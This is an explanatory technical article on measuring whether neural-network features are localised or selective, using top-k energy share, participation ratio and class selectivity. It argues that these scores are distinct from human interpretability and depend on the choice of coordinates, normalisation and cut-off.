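# Measuring whether a learned feature is localised or selective: top-k energy share, participation ratio and class selectivity as proxies for interpretability

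## Learned features and what it means to call one localised, selective or interpretable

A neural network passes an input, such as the numbers that encode an image, through layers of simple arithmetic units to produce an output, such as a guess at what the image shows. Training adjusts these units over many examples to make the outputs correct, and some units come to respond to recognisable patterns, such as an edge, a patch of fur or the name of a city. A learned feature is such a unit, or a weighted combination of units, and researchers describe it by its weights and its responses to inputs. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain networks by finding these features and working out what they do.

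A large network has too many features to inspect one at a time, so researchers score them with metrics that are quick to compute, such as the top-k energy share, the participation ratio and the class selectivity index. Papers report these scores as evidence that a feature is "localised" or "selective", and some also conclude that the network has become more interpretable. That conclusion needs a separate argument, because being localised or selective is not the same as being interpretable.

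### A unit with 784 weights

The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each one amounts to a list of 784 brightness values. Consider a hidden unit (one that lies between the network's input and its output) that takes in the whole image. It has one weight for every pixel, and the list of 784 weights is its weight vector. The network multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function $\phi$, often one that replaces negative numbers by zero. The result is the unit's activation:

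$$a = \phi\left(\sum_{i=1}^{784} w_i x_i + b\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, $w_i$ its weight and $b$ the bias. The weights stay fixed once training is over, while the activation changes from image to image. Each image also has a class label, the digit from 0 to 9 that it shows. The label does not enter the formula. Training uses it as the right answer, and researchers use it afterwards to sort the activations into groups.

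Each weight corresponds to a pixel, so the weight vector can also be drawn as an image. *Autoencoder Node Saliency* (2017) does this for units trained on MNIST. Most of the weights are zero, but one unit has a patch of slightly negative weights in the centre, and another has a region at the bottom left that seems to separate twos from sevens. Such images may suggest what a unit does, but they can't be drawn this way for deeper layers, where the weights attach to the outputs of other units and no longer line up with places in the input image. In a convolutional network, each filter slides across the whole image and produces a map of activations, called a channel. By convention, the average of this map counts as the unit's output.

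### Features as directions

Single units are often a poor place to look for features because many of them respond to several unrelated things, a property that *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* (2023) calls mixed selectivity. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that natural data contain more features worth representing than a layer has units, so the network stores them along overlapping directions. A direction assigns a weight to each unit, say 0.8 to one and −0.6 to another, and its activation is the weighted sum of the units' activations. A high-dimensional space can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) presents such directions as a promising alternative to single neurons because they seem to encode single identifiable patterns more consistently.

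The common tool for finding learned features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the model being studied. Its encoder converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the original activations by adding up one learned direction for each active feature, scaled by how active the feature is. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt copy and the total feature activation, and the second penalty keeps the list sparse. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). One feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The rebuilt activations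 accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so an autoencoder of this kind may leave a good part of a layer's activity undescribed.

A dictionary feature has a direction vector and responses, so the same scores apply to it as to the unit with 784 weights.

### Localised: a fact about a vector

To call a feature localised is to say that a few entries of its vector hold most of the energy. The energy of an entry is its square, and researchers usually divide it by the sum of all the squares, which gives the normalised energy

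$$p_i = \frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

so that the energies add to 1. Take a vector with the four entries 3, −1, 1 and 1. The squares are 9, 1, 1 and 1, their sum is 12, and the normalised energies are 0.75 for the large entry and about 0.083 for each of the others. Squaring discards the sign, and it favours big entries: a weight three times as large has nine times the energy. Dividing by the total removes the scale, so a vector and its tenfold enlargement get the same energies. If all 784 weights of the digit unit were equal, each would hold 1/784 of the energy, or roughly 0.0013.

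This calculation depends on the choice of coordinates, but not on input images, labels or human judgement. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a network of 100 hidden units on synthetic images of 28 by 28 pixels. After training, about half the units had weights clearly different from zero only in one small region. The others developed wave-like patterns across the grid, which count as spread out when the coordinates are pixels. But these patterns were combinations of a small number of frequencies, so the same weights would count as concentrated if the coordinates were frequencies.

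Localisation can also come from the data, without any link to what people find meaningful. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) traces it to the excess kurtosis of the inputs, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with those of a bell curve. The weights became localised when excess kurtosis was negative but not when it was positive, and the random starting weights hardly affected the outcome.

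### Selective: a fact about responses and labels

A feature is selective when it responds more to one labelled category than to the others. Meta AI (2020) gives the standard example of a neuron that activates for images of cats and not for other images. Measuring selectivity requires a labelled dataset and the feature's activation on each input, but not the model's weights.

Whether a feature counts as selective depends on the labels. A unit that responds to fur may look unselective when the labels name a hundred kinds of furry animal, and highly selective when they are "mammal" and "vehicle". It also depends on the measure. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) scores sparse autoencoder features by class purity, which is the fraction of a feature's activating inputs that belong to the most common class among them. The class selectivity index instead compares average activations between classes,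 so a feature can score high on one measure and lower on the other.

### Interpretable: a fact about people

Interpretability is harder to define. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) states that the field has no consensus on how to measure it, and so asks raters whether they can find an explanation for a feature's behaviour. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) uses a stricter test. Participants see some images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then predict which of two new images activates it more. The unit's interpretability score is the fraction of correct answers, and guessing yields 0.5.

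Other versions change who makes the prediction or what is predicted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, subtracts people's accuracy at predicting a model's behaviour without an explanation from their accuracy with one, so the score measures only what the explanation adds. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes automated systems in which a language model replaces people by writing a description of a feature, which a prediction task then tests. All of these scores depend on the judge and on how the feature is presented, as well as on the feature itself, so changing the judge or the example images may change the score even if the network stays the same.

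### Why none of the three contains another

Three invented units on the digit images are enough to pull the claims apart.

Suppose a unit has all its energy in five pixels scattered over the middle of the image, with some weights positive and some negative, placed so that every digit excites the unit about equally on average. The unit is extremely localised but has no preferred digit. The images that excite it most would be of various digits whose strokes happen to cross the positive pixels and miss the negative ones, and a person looking at them would probably find no theme. The same person might do better if shown the weights, which is one reason to state what the judges saw. Localisation in the energy sense also does not depend on where the pixels are, so five scattered pixels get the same score as five adjacent ones.

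A unit could have weights spread across the whole image and fire on only one in twenty images of a 3, for no visible reason, and never on any other digit. Its average activation would be above zero for 3s and exactly zero for everything else, so its class selectivity index would be 1, the maximum. Anyone who labelled it a "3 detector" and expected it to fire on every 3 would be wrong for nineteen out of twenty of them. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) guards against this case by multiplying the index by the neuron's coverage of its class. If coverage means the share of 3s on which the unit fires, the score drops to 0.05. This corrects the index for rarely firing units, but it still doesn't test what a person can predict.

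Finally, a unit with the same positive weight on every pixel measures the total amount of ink. People who see a row of bold digits next to a row of faint ones will quickly understand this and predict the unit's response to new images well. But its energy is spread equally across all pixels, and its response depends only slightly on the digit, since a zero takes somewhat more ink than a one but a heavy pen thickens them all.

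Units in trained networks can also be selective without being localised. Ingrosso and Goldt trained a network to distinguish images that vary over short distances from images that vary over longer ones, and it got more than 98% right. Units with localised weights detected the longer-range class, and units with wave-like weights detected the shorter-range class. On that description, both groups were selective, but only the first was localised. Ingrosso and Goldt then replaced the images with blurrier ones that had the same correlations between pairs of pixels but no sharp edges. The localised units disappeared and accuracy fell slightly, but the units still divided evenly between the two classes.

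### How papers run the claims together

In *NM-Hebb*, Miličević and Grbić (2025) propose a training method that they say makes convolutional networks more interpretable. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they report that the average fraction of images on which a filter fires close to its own maximum fell from 0.480 to 0.189. The proportion of filters with a noise-like shape fell from 64% to 18%, and the number whose active regions overlap with a labelled texture rose from 74 to 314, out of 512. These changes are large, but the three measures capture different things. The firing fraction describes a filter's responses without using class labels, while the noise measure describes the shape of its weights. The overlap with labelled textures comes closest to human meaning, but the paper has no experiment in which people try to predict or recognise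 what a filter responds to. The evidence supports the claim that the filters are more selective, smoother and match more textures, but the claim that the network is more interpretable goes beyond it.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measures the share of a feature's positive effect on the vocabulary that falls on its top k tokens. It also measures the entropy of that effect, which is low when a few tokens dominate. The paper interprets concentration as "suggesting clearer feature semantics". That may be right for many features, but a feature whose whole effect falls on ten unrelated tokens would score just as well as one whose ten tokens are all names of rivers.

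An interpretable image can also be taken as evidence that a unit is selective. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) describes earlier work that generated the image that most activates one hidden unit. The image looks like a lighthouse, which is consistent with the unit being selective for lighthouses but does not establish it, because the image does not show how the unit responds to the thousands of images in the dataset.

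### What the three numbers report, and why researchers use them

The top-k energy share is the fraction of a vector's energy in its k largest entries. The participation ratio, applied to the energies, measures how many entries the energy is effectively spread across. The class selectivity index is the difference between a unit's average response to its preferred class and its average response to the other classes, divided by the sum of the two averages.

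These measures are attractive because they take little computation. The energy share and the participation ratio need only the weights when applied to a weight vector, and the selectivity index needs one pass over a labelled dataset. Human studies are slow and expensive by comparison. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing every unit of GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, would cost about 25,000 US dollars. Measures that are quick to compute can also be tracked during training, and Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio in this way to identify when the weights began to localise. Human judges could not work fast enough to do the same, or to assess a dictionary of 34 million features.

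Proxies that take little compute can be measured at scale, and *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) notes that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize". Training networks to score well on a proxy will raise their scores, but how much easier the networks become for humans to understand will depend on how strongly the proxy correlates with human understanding.

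The link between these three measures and interpretability is largely unexamined. The participation ratio comes from physics and class selectivity from neuroscience, while the energy share has the same form as the share of income that goes to a country's richest tenth. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complain that many interpretability studies skip controlled experiments with human subjects even when their stated aim is to explain something to humans. No study appears to have tested the three measures together against human judgement, though researchers have validated other automatic scores this way. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel report that their score correlates well with existing human measurements, and *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares its scores for clarity, similarity and polysemanticity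 (several distinct meanings in one feature) with what participants perceived.

The closest thing to a test of localisation is a side analysis in the 2023 study of nine vision models. It examined whether people find it easier to interpret units whose activation peaks clearly at one spot in the image, or units that rarely fire, and found no reliable relationship in either case. The analysis used activations, so it is only indirect evidence about scores computed from weights.

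## Choosing which numbers to measure

Any list of numbers can go into an energy share or a participation ratio, so the first decision is which list to use. "Concentrated" means little unless we specify over what, such as pixels, the units of a layer, training images or frequencies. Two people can apply the same formula to the same network and report opposite results because they chose different lists.

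For non-negative numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

The participation ratio of $n$ numbers equals $n$ when they are all equal and 1 when only one is above zero, so people read it as a count. The choice of numbers determines what is being counted.

### Pixels, units, images and frequencies

For the digit unit with 784 weights, the natural choice is to list the energies of the weights, which gives a result in pixels. In the next layer, the same calculation gives a number of units.

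The participation ratio can also be computed across a whole layer, using one number per unit. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 31. Networks often "grok" this task, meaning they fit the training examples early and only much later start to get new ones right. The researchers measured the length of each unit's vector of outgoing weights in the first hidden layer, then divided the participation ratio of these lengths by 256, the number of units. Ordinary training gave 0.60, the value expected if 154 units had equal lengths and the other 102 had length zero. When they rescaled the training signal so that every unit received the same amount of it, the value rose to 0.99, equivalent to 254 equal units, while test accuracy fell from 0.998 to 0.976. These values measure how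 evenly outgoing weight is spread across the layer, so they don't show whether any one unit is localised.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) computed the participation ratio over training images in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. They added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to a standard set of photographs, so that a network could get the noise images right only by memorising them. They then found the directions in weight space along which a small change alters the network's output most, and calculated how much each image contributes to each direction. The participation ratio of these contributions, divided by the number of images, is roughly the fraction of images involved. In the first layer, this fraction fell about tenfold from the most sensitive directions to the least sensitive. Photographs contributed most to the most sensitive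 directions, and noise images contributed most to the least sensitive. This separation did not appear when the researchers gave a tenth of the photographs wrong labels instead of adding noise images. The ratio could also be computed over a feature's activations on many inputs, where it would measure how rarely the feature fires, regardless of its weights.

When a unit's weights form waves, we can measure how concentrated they are in frequency. In the addition networks, each unit has 31 incoming weights for each of the two numbers, and after training these tend to rise and fall regularly. Sager and colleagues broke each unit's weights down into 15 frequencies and computed the share of power at the strongest one, which is a top-k energy share with k equal to 1. The average share was 0.667 under ordinary training and 0.884 with the equalised signal. The change in training that spread the computation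 over more units therefore also made each unit more concentrated in frequency. Calling the network only "more distributed" or only "more localised" would be misleading, because both descriptions are correct.

### How a change of coordinates changes the answer

The participation ratio depends on the basis used to describe the feature. For example, suppose the weights on a row of 28 pixels follow a cosine with three full cycles, $w_n = \cos(2\pi \cdot 3n/28)$. Their squares add up to 14 and their fourth powers to 10.5, so the participation ratio of the energies is $14^2/10.5$, or about 18.7 pixels out of 28, and the feature looks spread out. After a discrete Fourier transform, only two of the 28 coefficients are nonzero, those for the frequencies $+3$ and $-3$. Each holds half the energy, so the participation ratio is 2.

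Some software merges the positive and negative frequencies and would give 1. A transform into separate sines and cosines also gives 1 for this wave, but if the wave moves sideways by an eighth of a cycle, its energy splits evenly between a sine and a cosine and the answer goes back to 2. Whether the answer is 1 or 2 depends only on how the transform counts a single frequency. The much larger difference between 2 and 18.7 comes from measuring over Fourier coefficients instead of pixels. This choice can also have the opposite effect, since a row with a single non-zero weight has an effective support of 1 over pixels and 28 over Fourier coefficients.

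A vector has the same total energy in pixels as in (suitably scaled) frequencies, because changing from one to the other amounts to a rotation. A rotation preserves the vector's length but can change how its energy is divided among the axes. Every vector is perfectly localised in some coordinates, because we can always choose an axis that runs along it. A localisation score is therefore informative only if the coordinates were chosen for a reason independent of the vector being scored. Pixels meet this condition because they are the form in which the data arrive. Units meet it because the function $\phi$ acts on each unit separately, which makes their axes different from other directions in the layer. Frequencies are a reasonable choice for remainders, which wrap around, and for images, where neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

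Frija-Altarac and Toews (2025), in *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, used frequency coordinates to analyse the 3 by 3 kernels of two older image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50. A kernel is the grid of weights that a filter applies to one input channel. The discrete cosine transform rewrites the nine weights as nine components that run from smooth to finely patterned. The smoothest is a constant patch, followed by a horizontal and a vertical gradient. The horizontal gradient has the weights −1, 0 and 1 in every row. Its effective support is 6 over pixels and 1 over cosine components.

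In the trained VGG16, the constant and the two gradients held 79% of the kernels' energy on average, and in ResNet50 they held 62%. Training produced this concentration in smooth components, since before training the energy was even across the nine components and these three held about a third. The even spread is expected, because independent random weights of equal variance still have equal variance after a rotation.

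These percentages are for three components that Frija-Altarac and Toews fixed in advance, whereas a top-k share picks the largest entries of each vector afresh. The three largest of nine random components hold well over a third of the energy simply because they are the largest, so a 79% share in a fixed set is a very different finding from a top-3 share of 79%. Energy is also a poor guide to how much a network uses a component. After they removed the other six components and retrained the remaining three for eight epochs (passes through the training data), both networks recovered more than 92% of their original accuracy, although the removed components had held 38% of the energy in ResNet50. Accuracy dropped significantly before the retraining, so the networks had been relying on the removed components in some way.

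### One name for several quantities

Papers use "participation ratio" for calculations that give different results on the same vector. For the vector from the first section, with entries 3, −1, 1 and 1, the participation ratio of the energies is $(9+1+1+1)^2/(81+1+1+1)$, or about 1.7. Using absolute values instead of energies gives $36/12$, which is 3. This second version, which Sager and colleagues use on their outgoing lengths, is the squared ratio of the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) to the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). It is never lower than the energy version, because squaring the entries first gives large ones a bigger share of the total. Switching from absolute values to squares can therefore make the same feature look more localised.

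The version of the participation ratio most likely to cause confusion uses eigenvalues. A researcher records the activations of all units in a layer on many inputs and computes their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each unit and the covariance of each pair. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. Their participation ratio estimates the dimension of the whole representation, meaning how many directions the activations effectively vary in. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a soft count of the non-zero eigenvalues, and cites earlier work in which that number of the largest eigenvalues typically accounts for 70 to 80% of the variance.

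The eigenvalue participation ratio has no fixed relation to whether features are localised. Suppose 100 units vary independently and by equal amounts. The ratio is 100, and each unit on its own is a feature with an effective support of 1. If all 100 units instead rise and fall together by equal amounts, the ratio is 1, and the only direction of variation has equal weights on all 100 units, so its effective support is 100. Rotating the axes changes the effective support but not the eigenvalues. A fall in the eigenvalue participation ratio therefore shows that a representation became lower-dimensional, but not whether its features became more localised.

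A single paper may use several versions of the participation ratio. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, study networks that predict what an agent will observe after a move. They use covariance eigenvalues for activations. For weight matrices, their appendix uses squared singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main directions), but their main text uses plain singular values because they consider that expression cleaner. A matrix with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 scores 1.7 by the appendix formula and 3 by the main-text formula. They checked four measures of a matrix's dimension, and all four fell as the longest possible move grew within the range they analysed, so the trend holds across these measures even though the level depends on the formula.

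| Numbers in the list | Formula | What the result counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energies of one vector | $\left(\sum w_i^2\right)^2 / \sum w_i^4$ | Entries that the vector effectively uses | Effective support |
| Lengths or absolute values | $\left(\sum a_j\right)^2 / \left(n \sum a_j^2\right)$ | Fraction of units in use | Sager and colleagues |
| Contributions of data samples | $\left(\sum c_i\right)^2 / \left(n \sum c_i^2\right)$ | Fraction of samples involved | Bernstein and colleagues |
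| Covariance eigenvalues | $\left(\sum \lambda_i\right)^2 / \sum \lambda_i^2$ | Dimensions of a representation | Chun and colleagues |
| Squared singular values | $\left(\sum \sigma_i^2\right)^2 / \sum \sigma_i^4$ | Effective rank of a weight matrix | Ratzon and Barak, appendix |
| Plain singular values | $\left(\sum \sigma_i\right)^2 / \sum \sigma_i^2$ | Effective rank, with a higher result | Ratzon and Barak, main text |

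You can tell which version of the participation ratio a paper uses from what the sum runs over and the power in the denominator. Fourth powers of weights mean the ratio is computed on energies, and squares of weights mean it is the L1/L2 version. Eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are already variances, so squaring them corresponds to taking fourth powers of activations. If the values never exceed 1, the ratio was either divided by $n$ or inverted. Inversion reverses the meaning, so high values of the inverse participation ratio indicate localised vectors.

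Dividing by $n$ matters whenever networks differ in size. Sager and colleagues also trained addition networks with 2,048 units per layer. Under ordinary training, these used 332 effective units, a fraction of 0.16, compared with 154, a fraction of 0.60, in the networks with 256 units per layer. In *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov–Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fernández, Jiménez-Cordero and Paris (2026) object to raw participation ratios because the largest possible value grows with the number of hidden units, so the same score may be near the maximum in a narrow network and far below it in a wide one. Their replacement runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for a single dominant entry at any network width, so it rises with concentration, whereas the participation ratio falls.

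The eigenvalue version has a further problem, which is that it depends on how much data went into it. Chun and colleagues show that for $P$ inputs, $Q$ recorded units and a true dimension $\gamma$, the usual estimate follows approximately

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{naive}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

provided that all three are large, the data are centred, and the inputs and units have activations of similar overall size. With a true dimension of 100, 500 units and 200 inputs, the estimate comes out near 59. With 2,000 inputs it would be 80, although the representation has not changed. The bias arises because the sums in the formula include terms in which an input is paired with itself or a unit with itself. Chun and colleagues remove it by averaging only over distinct inputs and distinct units, and they give a version that corrects for the inputs alone, which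 suits a network whose units are all on record. The effective support of a weight vector needs no such correction, since all its entries are known.

### Centring, standardising and rescaling

Most papers also do something to the numbers before the formula, often in half a sentence of the methods section.

Centring means subtracting a mean. Suppose 100 units vary independently, each with a mean activation of 3 and a variance of 1. The eigenvalue participation ratio is 100 if each unit's mean is subtracted first, but about 1.2 if it is not, because the shared offset then counts as one very large direction. Units that replace negative numbers with zero (ReLU units) cannot have a negative mean, so such offsets are common in practice. Chun and colleagues distinguish subtracting each unit's mean over inputs, which is the usual choice, from subtracting each input's mean over units. The two generally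 give different dimensions. Centring a weight vector is a different operation and can destroy the feature. The ink-measuring unit from the first section has the same weight on every pixel, so subtracting the mean weight leaves only zeros.

Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so that all dimensions have equal variance. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured the effect on the residual stream, the list of numbers that a language model updates from layer to layer for each token, in several models. In one set of measurements, standardising raised the eigenvalue participation ratio from 1.5 to 89 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.0 to 39 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 43 to 94 for OLMo-3-7B. Anyone comparing the raw values would conclude that OLMo's representation has about thirty times as many dimensions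 as Llama's, but the standardised values are nearly equal.

Reblitz-Richardson traces the gap to a few dimensions with huge activations. A single dimension holds 32% of the variance in Llama and 59% in Qwen, while the largest in OLMo holds 1.4%. These shares are too small to explain the raw scores on their own, since a participation ratio of 1.5 requires one direction with at least two-thirds of the variance. The figures are consistent only if other dimensions are correlated with the outlier, or if the shares and the participation ratios come from different samples.

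The raw participation ratio of 1.5 and the standardised value of 89 are both valid, but they measure different things. Standardising gives a dimension that barely changes the same weight as one that dominates the layer, yet Reblitz-Richardson cites earlier work in which removing the outlier dimensions disrupted the model. A paper should therefore report both values, or at least state which one it reports. The effect of standardising also varies within a model. At the last control token before Llama's reply, it raised the participation ratio only from 10.3 to 14.2.

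Outliers affect single features as well. Reblitz-Richardson extracted directions for different moral concepts in Qwen, and two of them had a cosine similarity of 0.90 in the raw coordinates because the same outlier dimension dominated both. A raw energy share would probably rate such directions as highly localised because of the scale of that one dimension rather than anything about the concepts.

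Rescaling a unit in a ReLU network can change the scores without changing the function the network computes. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ makes its activation $c$ times larger, because $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0, z)$. Dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ then leaves the next layer's input unchanged. For example, two units with outgoing weight vectors of length 1 have an L1/L2 participation ratio of 2. Rescaling one of them with $c = 10$ shrinks its outgoing vector to length 0.1 and lowers the ratio to 1.2.

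Rescaling a first-layer unit does not affect its effective support over pixels, since multiplying the whole weight vector by $c$ leaves each pixel's share of the energy unchanged. It can affect the effective support of a second-layer unit, whose incoming weights are outgoing weights of the first layer, because rescaling a single first-layer unit changes only one of those weights. Any localisation score over the units of a ReLU layer therefore depends partly on an arbitrary division of scale between layers.

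Sager and colleagues dealt with this by repeating their measurement in two other ways. They multiplied each unit's outgoing length by its average absolute activation, which cancels $c$. They also removed the units one at a time, recorded how much the network's score for the correct answer changed on average, and took the participation ratio of the changes. Equalising the training signal raised the activation-weighted value from 0.343 to 0.813 and the removal-based value from 0.422 to 0.801, so the increase was not an artefact of scale.

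The three measures give different counts of how many of the 256 units each network effectively uses. The ordinary network uses 154 by outgoing lengths, 88 by the activation-weighted measure and 108 by removal. The equalised network uses 254, 208 and 205, respectively. The claim that equalising makes a network use more of its units is well supported, since all three counts rise, but the claim that it uses 99% of them holds only for the outgoing lengths.

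## Measuring concentration by the top-k energy share

To compute the top-k energy share of a vector, square its $n$ entries, divide each square by the sum of all the squares, sort the results from largest to smallest, and add up the first $k$. If $p_{(1)} \ge p_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge p_{(n)}$ are the sorted energies, the share is

$$S_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)}$$

For the vector from the first section, with entries 3, −1, 1 and 1, the top-1 share is 0.75 and the top-2 share is about 0.83. The share can't fall below $k/n$, the value for an even spread, and it reaches 1 when $k$ or fewer entries are nonzero. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) describe a sparse representation as one in which a small number of coefficients contain a large proportion of the energy. The top-k share measures that proportion directly, although it is not among the fifteen measures they compare.

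Sorting discards the positions of the entries, so scattered pixels score the same as adjacent ones. Checking whether a unit's weights form a compact region requires a different measure. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) describes one for networks whose smallest weights are pruned over repeated rounds. It counts the pairs of pixels still connected to a unit at each offset, then fits a two-dimensional bell curve to the counts. The widths of the curve measure how far the connected region extends in each direction.

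### The cumulative curve

Plotting $S_k$ for every $k$ from 0 to $n$ gives a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Each step adds an energy no larger than the one before, so the curve never gets steeper. If the energy is spread evenly, the curve is a straight line. If the vector has only one nonzero entry, the curve reaches 1 at $k = 1$. The top-decile share is the height of the curve at $k = n/10$.

Economists have drawn this kind of curve for incomes since 1905 and call it the Lorenz curve. They usually add up incomes from the poorest person upwards, so the curve lies below the diagonal, and the higher of two curves that do not cross shows less inequality, as *Transform orders and stochastic monotonicity of statistical functionals* (2021) explains. *Geometry of Rényi Entropy on the Majorization Lattice* (Yadav and Shkel, 2026) starts from the largest share instead, so its curve lies above the diagonal.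 For shares of energy, this is the cumulative energy curve. With this ordering, a higher curve means more concentration.

The Gini index summarises the whole curve as twice the area between it and the diagonal. Hurley and Rickard recommend it because it is the only measure that meets all six of their criteria for sparsity, but they compute it from absolute values rather than energies. For the vector 3, −1, 1, 1, absolute values give 0.25 and energies give 0.5. A paper that reports a Gini index should therefore state which was used.

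If one vector's curve lies on or above another's at every $k$, a relation called majorization, no choice of $k$ can reverse their ranking. Yadav and Shkel note that all Rényi entropies, a family of measures of spread that includes Shannon entropy, also give the same ranking. In *Majorization*, Arnold (2007) recounts how researchers in different fields reinvented the relation under different names.

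However, the curves of two units often cross. Suppose unit A has half its energy on one pixel and the rest spread evenly over the other 783, while unit B has equal weights on a 10 by 10 patch. At $k = 8$, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.08. At $k = 78$, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.78. The curves cross between $k = 53$ and $k = 54$, so which unit counts as more localised depends on $k$. The participation ratio can also disagree with the top-decile share on such pairs.

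### Patches narrower than the cut-off

A tenth of 784 pixels, rounded, gives $k = 78$. If a unit has equal weights on $m$ pixels and zero weight elsewhere, each of those pixels holds $1/m$ of the energy, so the share is $k/m$ when $m$ is larger than $k$, and 1 otherwise. A single pixel, a 6 by 6 patch (36 pixels) and an 8 by 8 patch (64 pixels) therefore all score 1. A 14 by 14 patch has 196 pixels and scores 78/196, or about 0.40, slightly less than the score of about 0.44 for random Gaussian weights over the whole image.

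| Unit with equal weights on | $k = 8$ (1%) | $k = 39$ (5%) | $k = 78$ (10%) | $k = 196$ (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 patch | 0.22 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 by 8 patch | 0.13 | 0.61 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 by 14 patch | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Whole image | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The top-decile share therefore does not distinguish between features narrower than its cut-off. If training shrinks a unit's patch from 8 by 8 to 6 by 6, the score stays at 1. A small enough $k$ separates the two patches, but any $k$ above 1 still gives all sufficiently narrow features a score of 1.

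Trained weights are rarely exactly zero outside a patch, and a faint background can make the top-decile share rank the larger of the two patches as more concentrated. Suppose every patch pixel has a weight of 1 and every other pixel has a weight of 0.1. The 8 by 8 patch then scores 0.90 and the 6 by 6 patch scores 0.84. The background has nearly the same energy in both cases, but it makes up a larger share of the total when the patch is smaller. At $k = 8$ the order is correct, with 0.18 for the smaller patch and 0.11 for the larger one. A rise in the top-decile share could therefore mean that a unit's patch grew, or that weight decay (a training penalty that shrinks weights) reduced the background, rather than that the patch became narrower.

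### Fixed k or a fixed fraction

When we compare layers of different widths, it matters a great deal whether we define the cut-off as a number of entries or as a fraction of them. The two definitions are equivalent for vectors of the same length.

If $k$ is a fixed fraction of the inputs, a chart of top-$k$ shares by layer may show wide layers as more localised when units in every layer use the same number of inputs. For example, suppose one unit has 100 inputs and another has 1,000, and each has equal weights on 50 inputs and zero on the rest. The top 10% of entries hold 0.2 of the energy in the first unit and all of it in the second, whereas the top 10 entries hold 0.2 in both. If $k$ is a fixed number, the chart may show wide layers as less localised when their units use the same proportion of inputs. If both units spread their weights evenly over all their inputs, the top 10 entries hold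 0.1 of the energy in the first and 0.01 in the second, whereas the top 10% hold 0.1 in both.

Two of Hurley and Rickard's criteria distinguish a fixed $k$ from a fixed fraction. "Cloning" requires a score to stay the same when every entry is duplicated. The share with a fixed fraction meets this requirement, but the share with a fixed $k$ does not. Cloning the vector 3, −1, 1, 1 halves its top-1 share from 0.75 to 0.375. "Babies" requires sparsity to rise when zeros are added to the vector. With a fixed $k$ the share stays the same, and with a fixed fraction it rises unless it is already 1. Hurley and Rickard concede that cloning is an arguable requirement for some applications, and "babies" is arguable too for learned features. Some image classifiers, for example, pad the 28 by 28 digits with a blank border to make them 32 by 32. If the weights on the border are zero, the top decile grows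 from 78 pixels to 102 and the share for the 14 by 14 patch rises from 0.40 to 0.52, although the unit responds to each digit as before.

A fixed $k$ is better for judging how many inputs someone would have to inspect to account for most of a unit's weight energy, because the effort doesn't depend on how many inputs they can ignore. Setting $k$ to a fraction of the vector's length is better for judging whether a unit uses a small part of the input available to it. The fraction hardly works for very short vectors. A tenth of the nine weights in a 3 by 3 kernel is 0.9 of a weight, so rounding down gives every kernel a score of zero and rounding up gives the top-1 share.

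### What to report

The safest practice is to plot the whole curve, because it shows saturation and crossings that any single point hides. This takes no extra work, since the energies are already sorted. If there is no room for a plot, four values of $k$ such as those in the table above are a reasonable substitute, provided the paper gives both $k$ and $n$ as counts and explains the rounding.

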